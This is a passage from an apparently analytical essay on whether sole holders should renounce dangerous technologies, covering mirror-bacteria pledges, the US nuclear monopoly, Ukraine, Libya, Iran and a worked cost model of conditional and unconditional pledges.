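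Their main worry is that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, might mostly fail to notice mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. Mirror bacteria that got in this way could multiply until they killed the host. The same could happen in other animals and in plants. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some foods, but the authors think they could find enough to live on in many places. The authors could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

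They did not think careful laboratories would solve the problem, because accidents happen even in the most secure ones. Scientists could design mirror bacteria to depend on something that does not exist in nature, but this safeguard might fail, and somebody else might later remove it or copy the method without it. Medicines and resistant crops would protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

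Parts of this case rest on experiments. For example, mirror proteins resist being broken down in the way the immune system needs, and they do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. But nobody has observed a whole mirror organism. According to the news site KZ24, British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues answer that a bacterium the immune system ignores may not need any special means of infection. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a living mirror bacterium, and their main argument is that nobody should create one to find out.

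### What the scientists asked others to promise

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This pledge would lapse if the scientific judgment of the danger proved wrong, but not if a rival built the organism. In practice it may be close to unconditional, because the most convincing evidence of safety would come from studying a mirror bacterium, which the pledge forbids anyone to create. Adamala and colleagues would have to accept evidence from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria instead.

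They wanted governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders to refuse to support it. They also recommended preventing the production of a few advanced components, such as a complete mirror genome, and considering a system to monitor who buys certain mirror materials. Anyone who tried to build the bacteria would then face several difficult and expensive steps.

The case for ignoring what rivals do is stronger for mirror bacteria than it was for the hydrogen bomb. A country that suspects its enemy of building hydrogen bombs may want some of its own for deterrence. It would gain nothing from making its own mirror bacteria, because they would threaten its own population as much as the enemy's. The RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that the United States clearly commit to not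 developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.

Having many rivals is still a problem, because one careless or hostile laboratory would be enough. Kalra and colleagues think somebody might go ahead because they do not believe in the danger, are confident they can control the risk, or mistakenly hope to use mirror life as a weapon. They expect few reliable warning signs. They therefore want early agreement with other scientific powers, above all China, and warn that an approach limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The 2024 group was a start, since it included scientists working in China, India, Brazil, Japan and Singapore.

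### Whether to publish the danger

Meselson would probably have gone about it differently. He never wrote an article warning the public about biological weapons, and most of what he wrote went to a few officials. He worried that someone who had never thought of the idea would read about it and find it interesting. A 1999 memorandum by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, is evidence that this can happen. He wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

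Adamala and colleagues published their warning in the widely read journal *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report. This created what Bostrom would call an attention hazard, but they had better reasons than usual for accepting it. They most needed to persuade academics in several countries who were working openly, some with public money, and it would have been difficult to ask them all to stop without saying why. Szilard's private approach to Joliot in 1939 had failed partly because so few people seemed to be behind it.

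It also helped that a terrorist who read the article could not yet act on it. The authors thought that making mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments. *Mirror life* (2025), the slides for a talk in April 2025, put it at 10 to 30 years away. This protection will weaken as the methods become cheaper, and the warning will still be available. In an article published by Think Global Health, some of the scientists involved admit that if the technology became feasible, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

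Kalra and colleagues go further and argue that secrecy would be impossible, because the materials and skills already exist in many countries, and destabilising, because others might suspect a weapon if American scientists studied mirror life in secret. The 2024 group had a similar concern about research on defences, such as ways to detect mirror bacteria, and wanted international teams to do it openly and without making the organism. That is much stricter than Nixon's 1969 order, which let American officials decide for themselves what defensive research required.

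### Conferences and recommendations

The first formal pledges came quickly. In February 2025, at a meeting marking fifty years since biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have said that they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, or that the work they do support should avoid enabling it. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

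The 38 scientists who issued the warning also planned conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. One of them, Ruslan Medzhitov, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. The Paris and Manchester meetings took place in 2025, and KZ24 reports that the Singapore meeting followed on 28 September 2026. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The American National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) is a weaker kind of document because it records what participants said at a workshop on the subject and makes no joint recommendations.

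None of these statements is a law against creating mirror bacteria. A funder's refusal stops people who need that funder's money, but it doesn't stop a private company, or a government that pays for the work itself. These statements do much less than Nixon did in 1969, when he could order the army to stop. But there is also much less to undo, because no officers have built careers on mirror bacteria and no country has to prove that it destroyed a stockpile.

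### The line between molecules and life

The strongest opposition has come from people who work on mirror molecules rather than mirror organisms. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and tends not to react against them, so they may make good long-lasting drugs. Evans (2025) also mentions possible uses in making medicines and materials more cheaply, building sensors, cleaning up pollution and studying the origin of life. One laboratory has made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and parts of a mirror ribosome, the structure that would build mirror proteins.

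Adamala and colleagues say they want no new restrictions on mirror molecules for research or medicine. They think these molecules can be made without mirror bacteria, which is one reason they consider the benefits of the bacteria too small to justify the risk. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the signatories stress that they are passionate defenders of free research and do not often call for a ban.

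Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist and a leading maker of mirror molecules, was not reassured. In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, he asked whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should be stopped. He argued that mirror life is a distant prospect with countless unanswered questions, and that scientists should weigh the facts and the benefits of the wider field before deciding on restrictions. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but the signatories had interests too. Some of them were giving up a goal of their own, which makes their warning more credible but does not show where the restrictions should begin.

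If mirror bacteria are decades away, there is less need to restrict useful research now, and scientists can use the time to learn more. But an early pledge is easier to make, because fewer people have money or careers at stake. In 1969 Nixon could give up biological weapons fairly easily because he had nuclear weapons to rely on. Similarly, biologists can easily give up mirror bacteria if chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, but this will be much harder if a valuable drug turns out to need a mirror ribosome or something still closer to a cell.

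The ribosome is the hardest case, because it could make mirror proteins for medicine but would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. The booster raised a similar problem for the 1949 pledge, because permitted work on it could have led to the hydrogen bomb. A rule that bans only the last step would protect nearly all the useful research, but a laboratory that changed its mind would have little left to do. Banning the ribosome too would leave several more years of difficult work between the permitted research and a living cell, and others would be more likely to notice that work. This seems worth some loss of useful research if the 38 scientists are even roughly right about the danger, but the size of the loss depends on medicines that nobody has yet developed.

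## What renunciation costs in deterrence and self-defence

A country loses no protection by giving up mirror bacteria, but one that gives up a weapon may lose the ability to answer an attack in kind. It may also lose protection against other attacks, such as an invasion by a larger army, and it may lose some bargaining power if rivals have been giving way to it because of the weapon. These losses can differ greatly in size.

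### When another weapon can answer

A sole holder has nobody to retaliate against in kind until a rival builds the weapon. Even then, it loses little by renouncing the weapon if it can do as much damage with another, because an attacker that expects to lose its cities has little reason to care which weapon destroys them. The scientists of 1949 counted on atomic bombs to retaliate for a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack, and Nixon counted on nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones.

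Relying on a stronger weapon can encourage other countries to want it. The physicist Drell, in *From the Past to the Present*, objected when the administration of George W. Bush said that a nuclear response to biological weapons would be appropriate. He argued that if the world's strongest nation needed nuclear weapons to protect itself against biological weapons, other countries would conclude that they needed them too. He wanted the United States to respond forcefully by other means, and approved of its threat to try Iraqi commanders for war crimes if they used chemical or biological weapons. He also thought nuclear weapons were poorly suited to destroying an enemy's underground stores of germs, because the blast reaches further than the heat and radiation that would neutralise them.

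Drell's objection is a reason to say less about nuclear retaliation, but an enemy would still know it was possible. Nixon's example is therefore a poor guide for a state considering giving up its strongest weapon, because that state would have no comparable weapon left.

### What the American monopoly was worth

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 suggests that being the only state with a weapon may bring little bargaining power. Carnegie Corporation of New York, summarising Holloway's history, reports that the American government never devised a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions from Moscow. Stalin expected threats and responded by taking a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe. He also knew from Fuchs how few bombs the United States had: nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948.

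American officers also had doubts. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assessed an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that the study concluded the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

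The monopoly may still have made Stalin more careful. When he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. Some American officials concluded that the threat had worked. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one, and he ended the blockade only after the airlift had kept the city going for most of a year. Bas and Coe (2012) note in *Arms Diffusion and War* that he became more aggressive once he had his own bomb, most clearly over Korea. So the bomb probably gave the United States some protection, but it is hard to name anything Stalin conceded because of it.

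Political scientists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means using threats to make another state change what it is doing. They disagree about whether nuclear weapons help with compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats of this kind from 1918 to 2001 and found that those made by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and that using them as punishment would do the user too much harm. By contrast, Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* presents research in which states with a nuclear advantage succeeded at compellence more often. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position. They find that nuclear compellence has succeeded about 30% of the time, and expect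 it to work better when one side can do far more nuclear damage than the other.

A sole holder has the greatest possible relative advantage of this kind, but a few bombs are of little use against a country the size of the Soviet Union. If Downes and Glaser's argument is right, the American monopoly was worth little in 1946 and would have been worth more if it had lasted into the 1950s.

Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject the case for nuclear superiority. They re-examine four crises that its supporters cite, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and argue that the leaders found a larger arsenal irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. They think a state needs only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate. If they are right, a state can safely give up its lead in nuclear weapons, but their argument does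 not support giving up the last of them. The argument also covers only attacks on a state's own territory. An American promise to defend Berlin or Taiwan is harder to believe, and they accept that this problem has never been fully solved.

### Calls for a preventive war

A monopoly can also tempt its holder to attack a rival before the rival has the weapon. In June 1946 Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He seems to have been venting, but some of his officers were serious about striking first. According to Gentile, the final report of the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini argued that Americans should change their idea of what counts as aggression, so that their forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs to draw Truman's attention to them, and told him that the decision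 was political.

The best-known public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. In August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post. Truman rejected the idea in his memoirs, writing that war prevents only peace.

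Historians usually explain why the United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union by the burden of such a war or by moral objections to it. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, had few bombs and did not know enough about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a small attack. Bas and Coe find this explanation incomplete because the United States greatly expanded its forces in only two years after 1950, and could have done the same in 1946 had it wanted to. They suggest that it saw no hurry, because American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with only a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. A government that expects several more years of monopoly can put off both the war and the expense of preparing for it. Bas and Coe admit that this does not prove the burden would have been acceptable if the Americans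 had known when the Soviet test would come.

### When a rival's progress causes a war

Their explanation comes from a mathematical model in which two states are in dispute and only state A has the new weapon. B may soon have it too, and will then demand better terms. B cannot make a believable promise not to do this, so all it can offer A is concessions in the meantime. A attacks if even the largest possible concessions are not enough. Slightly rearranged, Bas and Coe's condition for war is:

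λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (s − c_A − c_B) > 1 − p + c_A

Here λ is the chance that B gets the weapon in any one year, and δ is how much both sides value next year relative to this one. A's chance of winning a war now is p, and it falls by s once B is armed. In a war, A loses c_A and B loses c_B every year, measured as shares of what they are disputing.

Suppose A would have a 90% chance of winning now but only 50% later, δ is 0.95, and each side would lose 10% of the prize every year as a result of war. A should then attack if B's yearly chance of getting the weapon is above about 5%. If each side would lose 15%, the threshold rises to about 13%. At 20% each, A should not attack even if B is certain to succeed within the year, because the losses from war would equal the value of the monopoly. These numbers are only illustrative, but the threshold is clearly very sensitive to small changes in the expected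 losses from war.

When B's chances improve over time, A has a reason to wait until B has almost succeeded. B then has a reason to hide its progress, and may finish while A is still waiting. Bas and Coe think this is roughly what happened in 1949.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies the earlier decision to start a weapons programme. If everyone can see that decision, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and there is peace. If a state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to present others with a finished weapon. Its enemies know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description, since Iraq no longer had the weapons the American government said it was looking for.

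Renunciation ends A's monopoly, and so removes A's motive to fight a war to protect that monopoly. But in Bas and Coe's model, war can also start when neither side has the weapon, if both know how powerful it would be and one expects the other to get it first. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967, which some historians attribute partly to Egyptian and Soviet fears about Israel's nuclear programme, though others dispute this. A former holder that could rebuild in a few months might cause the same fear. Inspections could then protect both the former holder and its rivals by showing that it is not rebuilding.

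### Why a secret weapon cannot deter

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but does not tell anyone in time. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real problem, which is that some capabilities stop working once the enemy understands them. A tank is different, because an enemy that learns about it still has to face it. In the 1960s the American navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the Americans took years to recover part of what they had lost.

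A state could announce that it has a secret capability, but its enemies may think it is bluffing. If it demonstrates the capability, they may learn how to counter it. Green and Long suggest hiding a capability if it is irreplaceable and cheap to counter, and revealing it if the holder has others like it and the enemy will be slow to respond. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. Changing the Soviet communications system would have been expensive, and the air defence forces were likely to resist the change. Their paper *Conceal or Reveal* makes a similar argument about long peacetime rivalries.

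A holder can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union know that the aircraft worked while feeding it false technical information. Holmes (2020), reviewing their later article in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach and adds that a very secret weapon may work badly in war because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions.

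For a sole holder, however, even a demonstration that hides the details shows others that the technology is possible. The Soviet Union could not quickly copy a stealth aircraft, but the aircraft was still evidence that stealth was worth pursuing. Giving up a completely secret weapon does not weaken deterrence. The holder loses only the chance to surprise an enemy in a future war or to reveal the weapon in a crisis, as South Africa planned to do with its bombs.

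### Ukraine

People who oppose giving up weapons most often cite Ukraine. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and several thousand smaller nuclear weapons on its territory, which together made up the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile. The smaller weapons went to Russia by May 1992.

Moscow kept the launch codes for the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, and an agreement among the former Soviet republics gave Ukraine's president only a say in any decision to use them. Ukraine took charge of the missile bases and the officers who ran them. It also had factories that had built Soviet missiles, and engineers who might in time have found a way round the codes. But it had no plants for making warheads or enriching uranium, so it would have struggled to maintain the warheads as they aged. Many of the missiles were designed to reach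 the United States and were badly suited to nearby targets in Russia, though Ukraine also had bombers with cruise missiles. Ukraine therefore did not yet have a working deterrent when it gave up the weapons, but it gave up a good chance of having one.

In return for giving up the nuclear warheads on its territory, Ukraine got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American aid and the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, Britain and the United States on 5 December 1994. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows. They also promised to seek immediate action by the Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. The English text uses the word "assurances"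 because American negotiators avoided "guarantees", which might have implied a duty to fight. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and supported an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. When Britain and the United States called a meeting under the memorandum, the Russian foreign minister refused to attend. President Putin suggested that the recent revolution in Kyiv had created a new state and that Russia had signed nothing with it. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country. Britain and the United States sent Ukraine weapons and money but did not fight, and the memorandum did not require them to.

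The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to give up the weapons, said he felt terrible about it. It seems unlikely that Russia would have sent an army towards Kyiv if it had expected a nuclear response.

It is less clear that Ukraine could have reached 2022 as a nuclear power. Russia would have had the strongest motive for a preventive attack while Ukraine was trying to gain control of the weapons, and Ukraine would have faced Western sanctions while its economy was collapsing. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea in a few weeks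 with very little fighting, and a Ukrainian threat to start a nuclear war over it might not have been believable.

Ukraine's position was also the opposite of a sole holder's. It gave up its weapons while Russia, a much stronger neighbour, kept thousands. Ukraine therefore lost protection against a Russian invasion and had no other weapon that could provide it. A state in that position needs more than a promise to consult.

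### Libya and North Korea

Libya gave up much less. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, but Libya had assembled only a few centrifuges and does not seem to have produced any enriched uranium. The United States flew the most sensitive equipment out in early 2004, lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

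In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and on 19 March American, British and French forces began bombing. NATO soon took over the campaign, and that October rebels captured and killed Gaddafi.

Three days after the bombing of Libya began, a spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry called the agreement with Libya "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". North Korean officials have repeated the point many times. In 2016 the state news agency cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein to defend a nuclear test. In 2018 North Korea threatened to cancel a summit with President Trump after an American official proposed Libya as a model for its disarmament.

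There are good reasons to doubt that the 2003 decision caused Gaddafi's death. Libya's programme was so badly run that it might well have failed to produce a bomb by 2011, and continuing it could have provoked an attack much earlier. A bomb would also have been little use against an uprising in his own cities. Gaddafi had kept some undeclared chemical weapons, but they did not deter NATO because it did not know about them. The new government disclosed them after his fall.

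Western governments might have hesitated to attack Gaddafi even if they had only suspected that he had a bomb. They had also welcomed him as a partner and then helped to overthrow him, which gave other rulers a reason to distrust similar offers. Western leaders could reply that they had promised Gaddafi better relations, not help against his own people.

North Korea's account of what it learnt from Libya is weak evidence of its motives. It had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before NATO bombed Libya, and it has an obvious interest in making its bombs look defensive. Other protections, including artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, had helped keep it safe for decades before it had a bomb. The bombing of Libya probably confirmed a decision that North Korea's rulers had already made. Still, the example may make it harder to persuade them to disarm, and it gives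 other governments an argument for continuing programmes they might have traded away.

### Staying able to build

Schell's weaponless deterrence was a plan for a world in which every state had disarmed, but a single state can also seek some protection by staying able to build a weapon. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has uranium enrichment technology, advanced industry and several tonnes of separated plutonium.

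In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found evidence that the ability to build nuclear weapons strengthens deterrence and gives a country more influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. These effects are hard to isolate because countries with this ability also differ from others in other ways. Japan, for example, is rich, has an American alliance and lets international inspectors monitor its plutonium, any of which may explain why nobody has attacked it.

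Iran had less of each of these advantages. By June 2025 it had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60%, close to the level normally used in bombs and far above what its power reactor needed. IAEA inspectors could still visit its main enrichment plants, but they complained that Iran had not explained traces of uranium at other sites. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

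Iran's ability to build a bomb therefore did not deter either country. People who favour nuclear weapons can argue that Iran should have finished one, as North Korea did, while people who favour restraint can argue that its enriched uranium made it a target and that it would have been safer with much less. Both may be partly right, because a state close to having a bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack but cannot yet retaliate with one. Israel also had reasons to act that summer that had little to do with uranium, since it had already damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

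The attack also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended co-operation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, such uncertainty makes another attack more likely even if Iran has decided not to build a bomb.

A sole holder that gave up its weapon would have some advantages over Iran. Its rivals would already know that it could build the weapon, so it would not need to alarm them by producing more material to prove it. They would also have no weapon of the same kind to attack it with, though this protection would weaken if a rival armed in secret. Miles (2018), in *Facing the central questions of nuclear disarmament*, shares Schelling's fear of a race to rebuild. He notes that Germany and the United States both sought the bomb during the Second World War, when few people understood what it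 could do, and he expects the temptation to be much stronger now that everyone knows. He concludes that disarmament might increase the risk of nuclear war unless states first settle the disputes that could start a major war. However, a war between states that had to build their bombs first would probably involve far fewer bombs than a war today.

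## A worked comparison of keeping the technology and giving it up

A sole holder that gives up a technology may delay a rival, but it will be unarmed if the rival succeeds anyway. A small model can show when the delay is worth that risk. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

### How long a rival has the technology

Suppose one rival has the same chance of acquiring the technology every year until it succeeds. At a yearly rate of h = 0.20, the rival has about an 18% chance of succeeding within a year and takes five years on average. At h = 0.05, the chance is about 5% and the average is 20 years. Economists have long modelled patent races this way, and *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) cites examples from 1979 and 1980.

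After t years, the chance that the rival still lacks the technology is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances over T years gives the expected time without it, (1 − e^(−hT))/h. The rest of the period is the expected time in which the rival has it:

T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h

Medical statisticians do the same subtraction. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* (Mozumder, Rutherford and Lambert, 2021) defines the years of life lost before a given date as the time up to that date minus the average time survived.

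Let T be 20 years, and let h be 0.20 if the holder keeps the technology openly and 0.05 if it gives the technology up. The rival then has the technology for an expected 15.1 years in the first case and 7.4 years in the second.

Two sources give reasons to expect a lower rate after a pledge. Bas and Coe assume that a state is at least as likely to acquire a weapon after its opponent has it as before, because the state then knows the weapon can be built and can spy on its opponent's work. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model in which one firm's early success helps its competitor by showing that the task is fairly easy. But neither source gives reason to think the rate would fall by three-quarters.

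Real rates are hard to estimate. The lower of the two used here is close to the 5.7% a year at which outsiders rediscovered RAND's software flaws, but a weapon also has to be built. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, happen to use the same two figures for secret attempts to build nuclear weapons. They get 0.05 by giving each of ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year, and let it rise towards 0.20 if hiding a programme becomes much easier than finding one. As a check, they count the secret programmes discovered since 1991, which gives a rate of 0.11. Leaving out two that began before 1991 nearly halves the rate, to 0.06. They do not offer their model as a prediction.

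### The cost of being unarmed

We assume that the holder suffers 1 unit of harm for each year in which both sides have the technology, and k units for each year in which only the rival has it. The holder suffers no harm in years when the rival does not have it.

If the pledge is unconditional, the holder is unarmed for all of the 7.4 years that the rival is expected to have the technology. A conditional pledge lets the holder start rebuilding on the day the rival succeeds. If rebuilding takes two years, the holder is then unarmed for at most two years, and for less if the rival succeeds in the last two years of the period or not at all. The average is 2 − (e^(−18h) − e^(−20h))/h, or 1.2 years.

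| Policy | h | Years the rival has it | Years the holder is unarmed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep openly | 0.20 | 15.1 | 0 | 15.1 |
| Unconditional pledge | 0.05 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4k |
| Conditional pledge | 0.05 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.1 + 1.2k |

The unconditional pledge is better than keeping the technology when k is below about 2.05, and the conditional pledge is better when k is below about 7.3. If k is 3, so that an unarmed year is three times as harmful as a matched one, the total harm is 15.1 for keeping the technology, 22.1 for the unconditional pledge and 9.8 for the conditional pledge. To break even with keeping the technology at that k, the unconditional pledge would have to cut the rival's rate to about 0.03 a year, an average wait of 33 years.

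Outcomes also vary widely around the average of 7.4 unarmed years. There is a 37% chance that the rival never succeeds in the 20 years and the unconditional pledge does no harm. If the rival does succeed, the holder is unarmed for 11.6 years on average. A cautious government would therefore want k well below 2.05 before it made such a promise.

### Whether rivals believe the conditional pledge

If both pledges slow the rival equally, the conditional one is better whenever k is above 1. The unconditional pledge is worth considering only if it slows the rival more. It might, because a rival has reason to distrust a holder that reserves the right to rebuild.

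Suppose this distrust leaves h at 0.10 under the conditional pledge. The rival then has the technology for 11.4 years, and the holder is unarmed for 1.7 of them. Even so, the unconditional pledge is the best of the three policies only when k is below about 1.7. The conditional pledge is best when k is between 1.7 and 3.2, and keeping the technology is best above 3.2.

A holder could earn more trust by destroying factories, which would also make rebuilding slower. If this raised rebuild time from two years to five but lowered h from 0.10 to 0.05, the conditional pledge would beat keeping the technology for k up to about 3.7, instead of 3.2. In this example, the slower pledge would also do better than the faster, less trusted one at every k for which either is worth making, so the holder gains by destroying its factories.

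### How large k might be

The best data on k come from nuclear weapons, and political scientists disagree about them. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that disputes and wars are more likely when only one of two states has nuclear weapons, and that war is much less likely when both do. This suggests a high k. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and found that two nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, whereas earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely. When only one state had the weapons, Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict but not more war.

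If wars were the only cost, their results would put k near 1. But they think low-level conflict increases because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. An unarmed state may avoid war by giving in to a nuclear state's demands, so k could be high even if nobody fights. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, finds that the evidence that nuclear states are more aggressive is not robust.

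These studies are also an imperfect guide to a former holder, because most states without nuclear weapons never had any. A holder's k depends heavily on its other weapons. k should be close to 1 if the holder has another weapon that can do similar damage, and much higher for a country in Ukraine's position.

### Changing the assumptions

Results from models like this can depend heavily on the numbers put into them. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) built a more elaborate one to compare ways of releasing or withholding an AI model, and tried thousands of combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied over a narrow range, and in 32.3% when they varied over a wide one.

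The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each pledge beats keeping the technology when k is below the figure shown.

| Assumption | Unconditional pledge | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.05 | 7.3 |
| Rebuilding takes five years | 2.05 | 3.7 |
| Pledge lowers h only to 0.125 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Pledge does not change h | 1 | 1 |
| Period of 10 years | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Period of 50 years | 1.4 | 8.3 |
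| Rival must complete two stages | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Each year of monopoly is worth 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Holder's own stock costs 0.1 a year | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| Two rivals | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Five rivals | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The most important assumption is how much a pledge reduces h. Commey points out that when a rival has several independent routes to a technology, such as theft and its own research, their rates add. Suppose that 0.05 of the original 0.20 comes from research the rival would do anyway, and 0.15 from the holder's example, its leaks and the fear it causes. The original figures assume that a pledge removes all of the 0.15. If it removes only half, h falls to 0.125 and neither pledge is attractive unless k is fairly low.

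A pledge that does not change h causes no delay. Bas and Coe describe a close case. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in northern New Zealand got muskets from European ships and began attacking southern tribes that had none. They expected the southern tribes to get muskets soon, because the traders were looking for new places to do business. If a northern tribe had given up its muskets, it still could not have stopped the ships from landing further south. A pledge could even raise h if the rival wants a monopoly and sees a chance to get one.

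A longer period makes the unconditional pledge worse and the conditional pledge better. Over 50 years the rival will probably succeed whatever the holder does, which leaves a holder that pledged unconditionally unarmed for decades. A holder that pledged conditionally is never unarmed for more than two years, and has more time to benefit from the delay. Counting losses for ever but discounting them by 10% a year gives thresholds of 2.0 and 6.5, so the 20-year cut-off does not distort the original result much.

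A constant rate also implies that a rival that has worked for ten years is no closer to success than a beginner. Bas and Coe note that success usually becomes more likely as a programme advances. The two-stage row allows for this by making the rival complete two steps in turn, with the same average total time as before. This makes very early successes rarer, so both pledges look better.

### Trouble during the rebuilding years

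The conditional pledge does well in most rows because the holder is unarmed only briefly after a rival succeeds, which assumes that it notices the success at once. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, find that a rival whose progress is hard to see sometimes arms by surprise. A holder that takes three years to notice and two to rebuild is no better off than one that notices at once and takes five to rebuild. But if the holder always had two years' warning, as Joe 4 would have given the United States, it would never be unarmed against an armed rival. The loss under the conditional pledge would then be 7.4, and the pledge would beat keeping the technology however large k is.

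The rebuilding years may also be worse than ordinary unarmed years, because the rival has a reason to strike before the holder finishes. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, feared this kind of race to rearm. If the danger makes each unarmed year under the conditional pledge twice as bad, the threshold falls from 7.3 to about 3.7.

Schelling also doubted that one date could describe how quickly a country can rearm. He wanted a schedule showing how many weapons it could have by each date. The first American programme took about five years to make two bombs, and he thought India might now need a few weeks. A rebuild time of two years could mean two years to make a single crude device, which might not be enough to match a rival that had kept building weapons.

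### What the model leaves out

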